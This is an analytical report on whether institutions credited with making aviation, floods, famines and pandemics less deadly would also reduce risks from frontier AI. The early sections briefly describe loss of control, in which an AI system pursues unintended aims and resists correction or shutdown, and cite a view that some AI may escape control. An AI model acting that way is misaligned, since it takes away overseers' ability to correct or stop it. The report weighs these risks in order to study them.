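# Social factors that reduced past technological risks, and whether they carry over to AI

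## The argument from past success, and how to test it

Several dangerous technologies, including commercial aviation, medicines and steam boilers, have become much safer since they were introduced. Better engineering accounts for part of the improvement. Historians and safety specialists credit another part to social arrangements: investigators who publish the causes of accidents, regulators who must approve a product before anyone sells it, insurers who charge careless firms more, workers who feel free to stop an unsafe job, scientists who give early warning, and governments that sign treaties. In this report, a *factor* is any institution, social habit or early action that people credit with reducing a risk. People disagree sharply about whether such factors will also reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), even when they cite the same history.

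Here, AI means *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the stronger systems that may follow. People worry about misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. They also worry about accidents, in which a system does damage that neither its makers nor its users wanted, and about loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The worst versions of each are *existential risks*, which are risks of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A factor that reduces one of these dangers may do little to reduce another. For example, insurers can use past claims to price ordinary accidents, but they have no claims data on loss of control of a system more capable than its operators.

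Written out, the argument from past success has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A factor reduced the harm from some past technology.
2. It did so across varied cases, so its success was not a quirk of one field.
3. Advanced AI resembles those cases in the ways that matter.
4. So the factor will help with advanced AI.

The argument is inductive, so its premises could all be true and its conclusion still false. The first premise is a claim about cause, so it isn't enough to show that a factor was present when things improved. The second helps only if the past cases differ in relevant ways. If the new danger is rare and large, ten industries that all had small, frequent, well-recorded accidents count as closer to one case than ten. The argument depends most on the third premise, which people who make the argument often leave unstated. *Transfer* is the use of a factor in a field other than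 the one where it was shown to work, and a *condition* is a feature that a field must have for the factor to work there. For example, accident investigation works only if somebody survives the accident and there is enough time to act before the next one.

### As a forecast and as advice

Some people use the argument to predict that society will probably cope with AI, because it coped with past technologies. Others use it to recommend strengthening the factors that worked before and building them where AI lacks them.

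The forecast had an early airing in 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss reasoning and AI. The question was whether the world's "elites", roughly the political and business leaders who make the large decisions, would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by people who had worried about it in advance. The hopeful case went in steps. Visible signs will precede such AI, because performance in most branches of the field has improved smoothly. Leaders who see the signs will take safety measures, as they did over asteroids. The measures will be good enough. Each step is plausible, but the uncertainties compound: someone who gives every step an 80% chance, given the steps before it, should give the whole chain only 51%. (Society might also come through by a route that the chain leaves out.)

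Muehlhauser (2013), in *Elites and AI*, gave "probably not" as his own answer and collected what others had said. He warned that the collection represented no particular group and was weak evidence of the truth, but it does show where informed people disagreed. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was hopeful. He pointed out that countries had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed, and that assassins killed political leaders less often than one might have guessed. He added that an AI catastrophe would threaten people now alive, so even leaders with no interest in the far future would want to prevent it. Ken Taylor, a philosopher at Stanford, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear technology. He said it emerged in wartime, when good use was unlikely, and he expected superhuman AI to emerge in a world that was handling everything else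 badly.

They also disagreed about incentives. Anna Salamon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from superhuman AI, argued that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so everyone has a reason to solve the problem together. The economist James Miller drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argued that a bet that either pays off or ends the world is attractive to an investor, because the lost stake won't matter if the world ends. Similarly, two rival countries might both prefer to go slowly but each go fast for fear that the other will. Another economist, Robin Hanson, called Miller's assumptions extreme but, as Muehlhauser noted, did not explain why. Miller's argument seems stronger than Salamon's, at least in its logic, because a shared interest in survival does not by itself produce restraint if each party gains from moving first. The forecast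 therefore needs some account of what would hold the parties back.

Advice to strengthen a factor requires much less than a forecast that all will be well. The advice is sound if strengthening the factor reduces risk and has acceptable drawbacks. The forecast depends on how much risk remains after all the factors have taken effect, and on whether anyone will adopt them in time. For example, a measure that would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 16% is well worth adopting, but the remaining 16% is too high to conclude that all will be well.

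The two uses can also work against each other. In many cases that people now count as successes, somebody became alarmed early and pushed for the measure that was later credited. A forecast that society will manage without special efforts therefore relies on a record that special efforts helped to produce. If enough people believe the forecast and relax, it becomes less likely to come true.

### The broad version: telephones, altruists and the Devil

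A more general form of the argument concerns broad interventions rather than any particular institution. A *broad intervention* is an effort to improve society's general ability to handle problems, such as promoting peace or education. A *targeted intervention* is an effort against one identified risk. The distinction comes from Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). *Broad vs. narrow interventions* is an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It refines Beckstead's distinction by counting causal paths and causal steps separately. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk along countless paths, each with many steps. Handing out bed nets saves lives along one path, fewer mosquito bites, and in a few steps. An effort with many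 steps along only one path is fragile, because it fails if any step fails. Having many paths protects an effort against the failure of any one of them, but it also makes the effort's results hard to trace, so claims that broad work succeeded in the past are hard to check.

The case for broad work rests largely on thought experiments about people in the past. Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and decides to help later generations talk quickly over long distances. This person knows almost nothing about how a telephone might work, so drafting designs would be pointless. It would be better to become a teacher, or to oppose political and religious threats to science, and leave the telephone to later people who will know more.

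Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, uses a later date. He imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as he can, but who lacks most of modern economics, biology, physics and probability theory. If the altruist tries to pick the one concrete issue that will matter most in later centuries, he will almost certainly pick the wrong one. But he might correctly guess that peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and institutions that benefit all sides will remain valuable. Tomasik's underlying worry is about side effects, which he illustrates with seat belts. Seat belts prevent injuries, but they also keep more people alive to eat meat, and they encourage driving, which adds to climate change and perhaps to political instability. Each additional consequence changes whether seat belts seem to do more good than harm. The difficulty remains even for someone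 who weighs these effects differently. Tomasik's answer is to prefer actions that look good across many scenarios.

The EA Forum entry also quotes the bluntest of these stories, by the writer Gwern Branwen. An Englishman in 1500 decides that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important task, so he spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. His research is worthless, but if he had worked, invested or made a scientific discovery, he would have contributed a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

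These stories are very similar, but their authors disagree widely about what to do. Branwen's hero should promote economic growth. Tomasik deliberately left growth and technology off his list of robustly good things, because faster technology might do more harm than good. Branwen's *Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (2014) later presented a model in which society grows first and spends more on reducing existential risk as it gets richer, though he wanted more research before anyone relied on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised a related growth model, in which risk eventually falls because a richer society chooses to devote more resources to safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of his paper, reports his objection that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. It also reports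 his doubts that more labour spent on safety would necessarily be enough, and that real societies will do what is optimal in the model. If he is right about the source of the danger, growth may increase the danger as well as the money available for protection.

The stories are weak evidence because they are thought experiments by people who knew how the next centuries turned out and could choose the date. Drafting telephone designs was absurd in 1500 but sensible in 1870, a few years before the first patent. Tomasik limited his doubt to guesses about what will matter more than a few decades ahead, and he granted that anyone who can pick a concrete area with decent precision could achieve high leverage. He credited that point to Beckstead (2013), *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, a talk that compared work on specific pivotal challenges with building general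 capacity and presented its thoughts as preliminary. The stories therefore leave open whether a person who worries about AI today is closer to 1500 or to 1870. For the systems that firms now sell, 1870 seems the better comparison, since people can examine them and see them fail. The answer is much less clear for systems far beyond these.

### Ord's two replies

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, answered the broad argument in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and the EA Forum entry summarises his two replies. His first is that most of the existential risk humanity now faces comes from technologies developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. The Englishman of 1500 had no such technology to work on, so targeted work should achieve far more now than it could have in earlier centuries.

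This reply refutes the simple inference from 1500 or 1800 to the present, but it doesn't show that anyone knows which targeted measures work, since a person may identify a hazard correctly and still choose a useless remedy. Nor does it make general conditions unimportant. Ord himself expects education, peace and prosperity to protect against existential risk. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reader's notes, records his estimate that existential risk over the next hundred years is about one in six, and that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, which would make war between great powers a larger contributor than most of the specific risks in the book. The notes include the fair objection that the chapter gives little support for such figures. Still, if the estimate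 is even roughly right, promoting peace, the standard example of a broad intervention, remains one of the more important things anyone could do about existential risk, and people can defend it on those grounds without relying on a comparison with 1500.

Ord also replies that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, so even people who disagree about the merits of the two should put the next unit of effort into the targeted kind. He told a seminar that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington.

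The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. A common simplification is that each doubling of spending on a kind of work buys the same additional benefit. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to the importance of the work divided by what people already spend on it. If broad work has 10,000 times the money, it must be 10,000 times as important for the next dollar to do equal good there. Because this ratio is so large, the reply holds even if the inputs are off by a lot. But the reply is only about the next dollar, so it does not imply that existing spending on schools or diplomacy was wasted, or that society could safely cut it. The reader's notes on *The Precipice* also raise doubts about whether returns to work on existential risk diminish, and whether money is a fair measure of effort when two projects of equal cost can differ greatly in effect.

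A different calculation gives some support to the claim that spending on AI risk in particular is too low. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Jones also estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and he notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. These figures measure what removing the danger would be worth, but judging whether money can remove it requires the historical record.

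Both replies also do little to weaken the version of the argument from past success that is based on accident investigation, insurance, outside approval and treaties. These factors fall somewhere between broad and targeted work. Their record comes from many fields, as with broad work, but a body that investigates AI accidents would be a targeted measure, and hardly anyone would call it overfunded. Ord's objections that past centuries are irrelevant and that existing broad programmes are already well funded therefore don't count against this version. It could still fail on the first premise, if the factor never caused the improvement, or on the third, if AI lacks a condition the factor needs.

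### Selection on success

*Selection on success* is the error of studying only cases that went well, so that whatever they share looks like a cause. For example, a historian who studies ten technologies that became safe, and finds that nine had an independent investigator, may well conclude that investigators make technologies safe, even though all ten also had engineers, newspapers and tax collectors. To avoid this error, the historian also has to study technologies that did not become safe.

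Take an invented example, in which the historian adds ten technologies that stayed dangerous and finds the same factor in seven of them.

| | Became safe | Stayed dangerous | Share that became safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor present | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| Factor absent | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the presence of the factor points to success. It is the chance of finding the factor in a success divided by the chance of finding it in a failure, which here is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Someone who starts with even odds that a new technology will succeed, and then learns that it has the factor, should multiply those odds by the ratio. The odds become about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%. Although nine in ten successes had the factor, finding it in a new technology raises the forecast by only six percentage points.

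The bottom row of the table matters more for advice. Only one of the four technologies without the factor became safe (25%), compared with 56% of those with it. If the factor caused that difference, a field that lacks it would have good reason to adopt it, even if its presence adds little to a forecast. But four cases are very few. If the factor made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to it about 29% of the time, and if a looser definition of "safe" turned one of the three failures into a success, the 25% would become 50%. The factor may also just tend to occur alongside the real cause, such as being in a rich country with competent courts. Counting cases can't show whether the factor itself made technologies safer. That requires evidence of mechanism: what the investigators found, who changed a design because of it, and whether the same accident then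 stopped happening.

Failures are also harder to find than successes. People abandon a bad technology and forget it, or they never write down what its regulators did. The record can't include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

A related difficulty is choosing which past cases to compare AI with. A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one, and advanced AI fits into several. It is a commercial product, like drugs and aircraft, but also a military technology that countries compete for and a global hazard with scattered causes. Even among global hazards, outcomes have varied widely. Countries gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer fairly cheaply, but carbon dioxide, which also harms everyone whoever emits it, has proved far harder to give up. Among the people Muehlhauser quoted, Bill Joy, a founder of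 the computer company Sun Microsystems, was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions, while Miller reasoned from the Cold War arms race. A longer list of precedents would not have settled their disagreement, because they differed over which features of the precedents AI shares.

### Carrying a result into a new field

That disagreement becomes easier to handle once the conditions are explicit. If a factor works well under some conditions and badly under others, its effect in a new field depends on how often each set of conditions occurs there:

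effect in new field = sum over conditions z of (effect given z) × (share of z in new field)

Each z is a situation in which the factor might have to operate, and the situations must not overlap. The factor's effect in each situation comes from the old fields, but the share of cases that fall under each z has to come from the new field.

Another invented example illustrates the formula. Suppose a safety measure cuts harm by 50% where people can correct errors after they appear, but by only 5% where they cannot. In the old field, 95% of errors are correctable, so the measure cuts harm by 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 48%. In the new field, 60% are correctable, so the same measure, applied just as diligently, cuts harm by 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 5%, or 32%. The measure still helps, but someone who applied the 48% figure to the new field would overstate its effect by half, even though the figure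 was correct for the old one.

The shares must be measured by harm, because counting incidents misleads whenever the rare ones are the worst. If 95 of every hundred errors are still correctable, but each of the other five does a hundred times as much damage as a correctable one, those five account for 84% of all the harm, and the measure cuts the total by about 12%. A field can therefore have an excellent record on everyday accidents and be almost unprotected against the accidents that matter most.

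The formula assumes that the effect under a given condition is the same in both fields, and that the list of conditions omits nothing important. It also needs a figure for the effect under each condition, which past cases may not provide. If uncorrectable errors were very rare in the old field, the 5% in the example is a guess, and more data from that field won't improve it. Premise 2 matters here because cases from varied fields are useful mainly when some of them include the difficult conditions that AI may bring.

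Much of the 2013 disagreement was about what share of the harm from AI will come from errors people can correct. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist whom Muehlhauser counted among the optimists, expected each hard problem of controlling AI to follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so that people would have practised before it mattered. In effect, he claimed that most of the harm will come from correctable errors, and those who regard AI as a normal technology make a similar assumption. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought some AI would probably cross a threshold and escape control eventually, and that any last-minute effort by leaders would likely come too late. Joy was hopeful but feared that a society that does the right thing only at the last moment may lose the chance to do it.

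If Christiano is right, the measure in the example cuts harm by about 48%, and there is a respectable case for forecasting that society will cope. If Dai is right, the cut may be closer to 12%. That forecast then fails, but the advice may still be sound, because a 12% cut in a large harm can be worth a great deal of money.

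## Wealth, accountable government and public trust

The case for broad interventions relies on general factors such as prosperity and good government. These are among the easier factors to test, because researchers can compare deaths from floods, storms and epidemics across countries with different incomes and politics. The comparisons suggest which qualities of a society save lives when something goes wrong, though none of these hazards is a new technology.

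### What money buys

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) examined how annual deaths from disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 varied with income, geography and institutions. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people.

The equal number of disasters makes it less likely that rich countries just have calmer weather, but the storms themselves could still differ. Tennant (2019), in *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality*, pointed out that a cyclone's path and strength largely determine how many people die, and that both may correlate with poverty. A study that ignores them could mistake the effect of weather for the effect of wealth.

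A country may have the money for protection against disasters and still not get it, because some protection depends on the government. Flood walls, for example, protect everyone behind them, whether or not they paid, so private buyers rarely build enough. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) argues that a state that can't raise taxes or complete public projects leaves its people more exposed to extreme weather. Corruption is a common reason for such failures.

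A larger problem with applying Kahn's result to technology is that growth can also make the hazards worse. Disaster researchers usually treat harm as depending on how severe the hazard is, how many people are exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. Getting richer makes people less vulnerable to earthquakes without causing more earthquakes, but wealth and science produce new technologies, including dangerous ones. If growth halves a society's vulnerability to some technology and also doubles the severity of the hazard, the harm stays the same. Kahn's data cannot show which effect is larger, because growth did little or nothing to worsen the hazard for most natural disasters in his period.

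### Rulers who can lose office

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen examined the Bengal famine of 1943 and found that food production had not fallen. Rural workers could not afford to eat because food prices rose sharply while farm wages fell. Sen argued that a government could easily prevent most famines by offering paid public work to the people most at risk. That did not explain why some governments do so and others let people starve.

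Sen found an answer in China, where tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961 and the scale of the disaster stayed hidden until after Mao's death. China had no free press and no opposition parties. Sen came to argue that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, a claim for which he is famous, according to Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*

His mechanism needs both information and a motive, because a dictator with accurate reports can still let people starve, and an elected government that doesn't know about hunger has no reason to act. Newspapers report hunger that local officials would prefer to hide, and opposition parties give rulers a political reason to respond. There is some direct evidence that newspapers matter. *Role of income and government responsiveness in reducing the death toll*, a study of floods in Indian states, describes earlier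 work by the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that state governments responded more to disasters where newspaper circulation was higher. This is better evidence than a comparison of India with China, because the Indian states share a constitution and much of their history.

The claim that famine *never* happens in a democracy is harder to defend. The blog post *Democracy might not prevent famine after all* (2009) presents an article that tested the claim on food crises in Bihar, India, in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Some critics say that Bihar was a famine by Sen's own definition. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe, where newspapers would still have reported a famine even though the government harassed journalists. The post argued that Robert Mugabe could not keep ruling against the people's wishes. On that view, a famine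 in Zimbabwe would count against Sen. Someone could reply that Zimbabwe was not a *functioning* democracy, but if every famine is taken as proof that the democracy wasn't functioning, no evidence could refute the claim. These cases are all consistent with the weaker claim that a free press and real elections make famine less likely.

Even the weaker claim has limits. Sen accepted that people starve to death in electoral democracies. Chronic malnutrition kills people gradually, makes fewer headlines than mass starvation, and rarely brings down a government. Accountability can also send help to the wrong places. The Indian flood study cites research finding that American presidents declared more disasters in states that were politically important to them.

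Governments have less incentive to prepare for a disaster than to respond to one, because voters see the cost of preparation and may never see the benefit. The political scientist Jennifer Bussell argues that rulers do prepare when past disasters and a strong opposition make them fear that the next disaster will threaten their hold on power, provided the state is capable of carrying out the plans. *Gimme Shelter*, a study of many countries over time, found that more democracy was associated with fewer people affected by natural disasters only where institutions worked well. Where institutions worked badly, more people seemed to suffer in democracies than in authoritarian states.

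### How much politics matters in a flood

Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed estimates in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*. They studied 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018, counting cross-border floods once for each country. For each flood, they accounted for its severity and duration, the number of people in its path, and local and national measures of development. They then tested whether adding a political measure, such as government effectiveness or recent deaths in armed conflict, improved predictions of the number of flood deaths.

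To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers fitted a model to the floods up to 2014 and used it to predict deaths in 311 later floods. They then repeated the prediction with every country given New Zealand's political scores, leaving the floods and levels of development unchanged. The average predicted death toll fell from about 93 per flood to about 48. The later floods were on average a tenth as deadly as the earlier ones, so the proportional fall of nearly half is probably more informative than the numbers of deaths. Changing one political measure at a time gave much smaller reductions in some cases, down to 4%.

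Peace was the most important political factor. Measures of armed conflict predicted flood deaths better than measures of democracy did, and contributed about as much to the prediction as economic development. Vesco and colleagues give the example of Libya, where a dam collapse in September 2023 may have killed more than 10,000 people after years of civil war and neglected infrastructure. India and Bangladesh, by contrast, have greatly reduced deaths from cyclones through better preparation. These findings support promoting peace as a broad intervention, at least for reducing flood deaths.

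The results also suggest that good government modestly reduced deaths in the typical flood and had a larger effect on the chance that a flood would kill a very large number of people. That is encouraging for anyone worried about catastrophes, but the worst floods are rare, so the estimates for them are uncertain.

### Trust in a pandemic

A government can build a flood wall without much help from the public, but in an epidemic it needs millions of people to stay home when they are ill or accept a vaccine. People are more likely to cooperate if they believe the advice and expect others to follow it.

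Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, looked for such an effect in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income and other background conditions, and made similar adjustments, including one for age, to the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die). Then they tested 28 indicators of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time, against the adjusted figures. At the usual 5% threshold, 28 tests would produce about 1.4 false positives on average even if none of the indicators mattered, so they used a stricter threshold of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%.

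Two indices of pandemic preparedness had no significant association with infections or with the fatality ratio. One was the Global Health Security Index, on which the United States had the highest score in the world just before the pandemic. The other came from evaluations that the World Health Organization organised after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Electoral democracy and government effectiveness also had no significant association with either outcome, which suggests that the flood results do not apply to every kind of disaster.

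Trust predicted infection rates much better. Trust in other people was the best social predictor, accounting for 16.5% of the variation between countries, while trust in government accounted for 7.4%. If these associations were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13%. But about 61% of the variation remained unexplained.

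Some of the evidence fits the idea that trust works through compliance. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections but had no significant link with the fatality ratio, as one would expect if trust changes people's behaviour and not their medical treatment. Among richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, it was also associated with higher vaccination rates. The explanation has less support for the months before vaccines. Bollyky and colleagues found that people reduced their movements more in less corrupt countries, but reported no such link for trust. Compliance also helps only if the advice is good, and a trusted government that gives bad advice can do more damage than one people ignore.

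### What a comparison of countries can show

Bollyky and colleagues said plainly that their study was not designed to find causes. Countries with low trust also tend to be unequal and corrupt, and a test of one indicator at a time cannot separate these. The problem is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose one more step of trust changes infections by −5 percentage points, while one more step of corruption changes them by +20. Suppose also that countries one step higher in trust are usually half a step lower in corruption. A comparison that leaves out corruption then gives:

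observed difference = −5 + (20 × −0.5) = −15 points

A government that raised trust by one step through an advertising campaign, but did nothing about corruption, would get a third of the benefit it expected.

Adding every relevant factor to the model doesn't always help. When Vesco and colleagues included both national income and local development, which are closely correlated, higher national income appeared to go with *more* flood deaths. That result disappeared when they dropped local development, so it isn't good evidence that poverty protects people from floods.

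Disasters may also make countries more autocratic, which could explain part of any link between autocracy and disaster. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) used the timing and strength of storms in island countries from 1950 to 2020 to estimate that storms lowered a standard democracy score by about 4% in the following year.

Finally, a country's preparedness may affect its data. A well-prepared country tests more people and records more of its deaths, so it can look worse than a country that undercounts them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries had more complete data on infections and deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributed much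 of the index's poor showing to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

The link between preparedness and death rates also changed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, better-prepared countries tended to have higher death rates early on (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). By July 2021, they tended to have lower death rates (a correlation of −0.55).

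These papers make it hard to say that preparedness was useless. But they don't fully vindicate the index, because Bollyky and colleagues had also adjusted for under-reporting and age and still found no link between the index and outcomes. The two sides used different outcomes and corrections, and the answer seems to depend on those choices. It would be unwise to rely heavily on a preparedness score, whether for diseases or for AI, until it has predicted outcomes.

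If peaceful countries reliably lose fewer people to floods, an insurer can use that correlation to make forecasts without knowing the reason for it. Advice requires knowing what would happen if somebody changed the factor, and the best evidence for that comes from changes within countries. Vesco and colleagues checked their results against such changes, and the political measures kept their influence. However, institutions change so slowly that 18 years of data contain few changes to learn from.

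### Capacity, trust and rules for AI

For AI, state capacity includes a government's ability to examine the most capable models itself rather than rely on developers' claims about what they can do. The United Kingdom set up the AI Safety Institute for this purpose in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Few other governments have anything comparable. The institute's technical staff test frontier models, sometimes before release, for dangerous capabilities such as attacking computer networks.

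The institute supplies the information in Sen's mechanism, but developers give it access voluntarily and it has no power to stop a release. If its staff find something alarming, someone else must have the authority and the motive to act. If Bussell is right, that motive will be weak at first, because rulers prepare when past disasters have made them fear the next one, and no government has yet lost office over an AI disaster.

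The public seems to want AI to be regulated. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published in 2025, 70% said AI needs regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. People are less sure that their governments can regulate AI effectively. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they trusted their own country to do so. In India, 89% said yes, compared with 44% in the United States, where 47% had little or no trust.

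More trust may have slowed COVID-19, but it wouldn't obviously make AI safer. The people who most need to comply with a rule on frontier AI work at a handful of companies, so the general public's behaviour matters less. Trust in government could still help by sustaining support for costly rules. Trust in AI systems, by contrast, could increase the danger if it leads people to rely on untrustworthy systems.

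In the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, public demand has not produced binding federal rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. As of October 2026, no general federal law requires developers to show that a frontier model is safe before they release it, and federal policy relies largely on voluntary commitments. People who tell pollsters that AI needs regulation may not vote on the issue, and Sen's mechanism starts to work only when rulers expect to lose votes over it.

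## Investigating accidents and near misses

Commercial aviation depends much less on voters to turn disasters into rules. When an airliner crashes, investigators work out the causes, publish them and recommend changes, and a regulator decides whether to make the changes compulsory. Airlines and regulators also collect reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. People who want similar arrangements for AI often point to aviation because flying has become so much safer.

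Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has measured the improvement by a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a commercial flight. The worldwide figures below come from his study with Jan Reig Torra, as listed in newmobility.news' *MIT: ‘risk of dying in a plane crash has halved every decade’* (2024).

| Period | One death per | Improvement on previous period |
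|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Passengers are now about 39 times safer than in the first period, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024). From the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, the risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every nine years. Single-year figures vary much more because so few airliners crash. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on board in 2024, up from one fatal accident and 72 deaths in 2023.

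### From wreckage to rule

Investigators need evidence that survives the crash, so airliners carry tough recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. American rules also require operators to report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that doesn't write aviation rules, investigates aviation accidents in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and runs air traffic control, so it would often be judging itself if it investigated alone. The NTSB covers about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year with help from manufacturers, airlines and other organisations, which it calls "parties". The parties know the equipment best, but they also have an interest in the result.

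Investigators try to separate their work from the question of who should pay. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an accident investigation. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports and conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though injured people can still sue and use the underlying facts. This separation gives pilots, mechanics and firms somewhat less reason to hide what they know.

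The board can only recommend changes. The FAA must respond, but it may decline. If it agrees, it can change a rule or a chart, or issue a directive that legally binds everyone who operates a particular type of aircraft.

Near misses have to be handled differently, because often only the people involved know about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

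In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA suited the job because it understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone.

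### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The chairwoman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later gave Congress the full analysis from the board's final report, in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

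The recorders showed that parts of two messages from the controller never reached the helicopter crew. He told them that the jet was circling to runway 33, but they did not receive the word "circling". About 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet, but a 0.8-second press of a microphone key in the helicopter blocked the crucial words. The crew said they could see the jet, and the controller left them to keep clear of it.

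Investigators then looked at the route itself. A helicopter that flew along the eastern shore of the river at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane landing on runway 33. On 11 March the board published an urgent recommendation to close that stretch of the route whenever planes were using the runway. On 14 March the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether, 44 days after the crash. (The FAA had restricted the airspace immediately after the accident, so it might have closed the route without the recommendation.)

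Slower changes remain unfinished. Some of the final report's 50 recommendations require equipment that would take years to install. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the House and Senate still had competing safety bills.

The investigation also found that the route could have been closed much earlier. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in what an NTSB investigator called "the very same location", according to FlightGlobal. One of the jet's pilots wrote to NASA's reporting system that his captain had turned hard to avoid the helicopter. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of the route. According to Homendy, the FAA adopted neither proposal, and members of the group remembered getting no explanation from senior managers. The group also asked the FAA to mark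 danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that word for movements on the ground.

Warnings kept accumulating for more than eleven years. Radar data showed 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which a helicopter on one of two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of an airplane. In 348 of them, the distance was 500 feet or less. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the board, reports that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

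Nobody put these facts together in a way that led to action. Price described six systems for reporting safety events and four for tracking aircraft positions, each with different rules about who could see the data. The jet's operator reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the radar-based measures. The Army had no programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its near-miss system contained no reports of close encounters near the airport. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision warnings in passing airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

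The FAA had access to most of the data, so its own failure is harder to excuse. One of its systems flagged 874 possible safety events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as a near midair collision. The FAA also could not show that it had done the yearly route reviews its own orders required.

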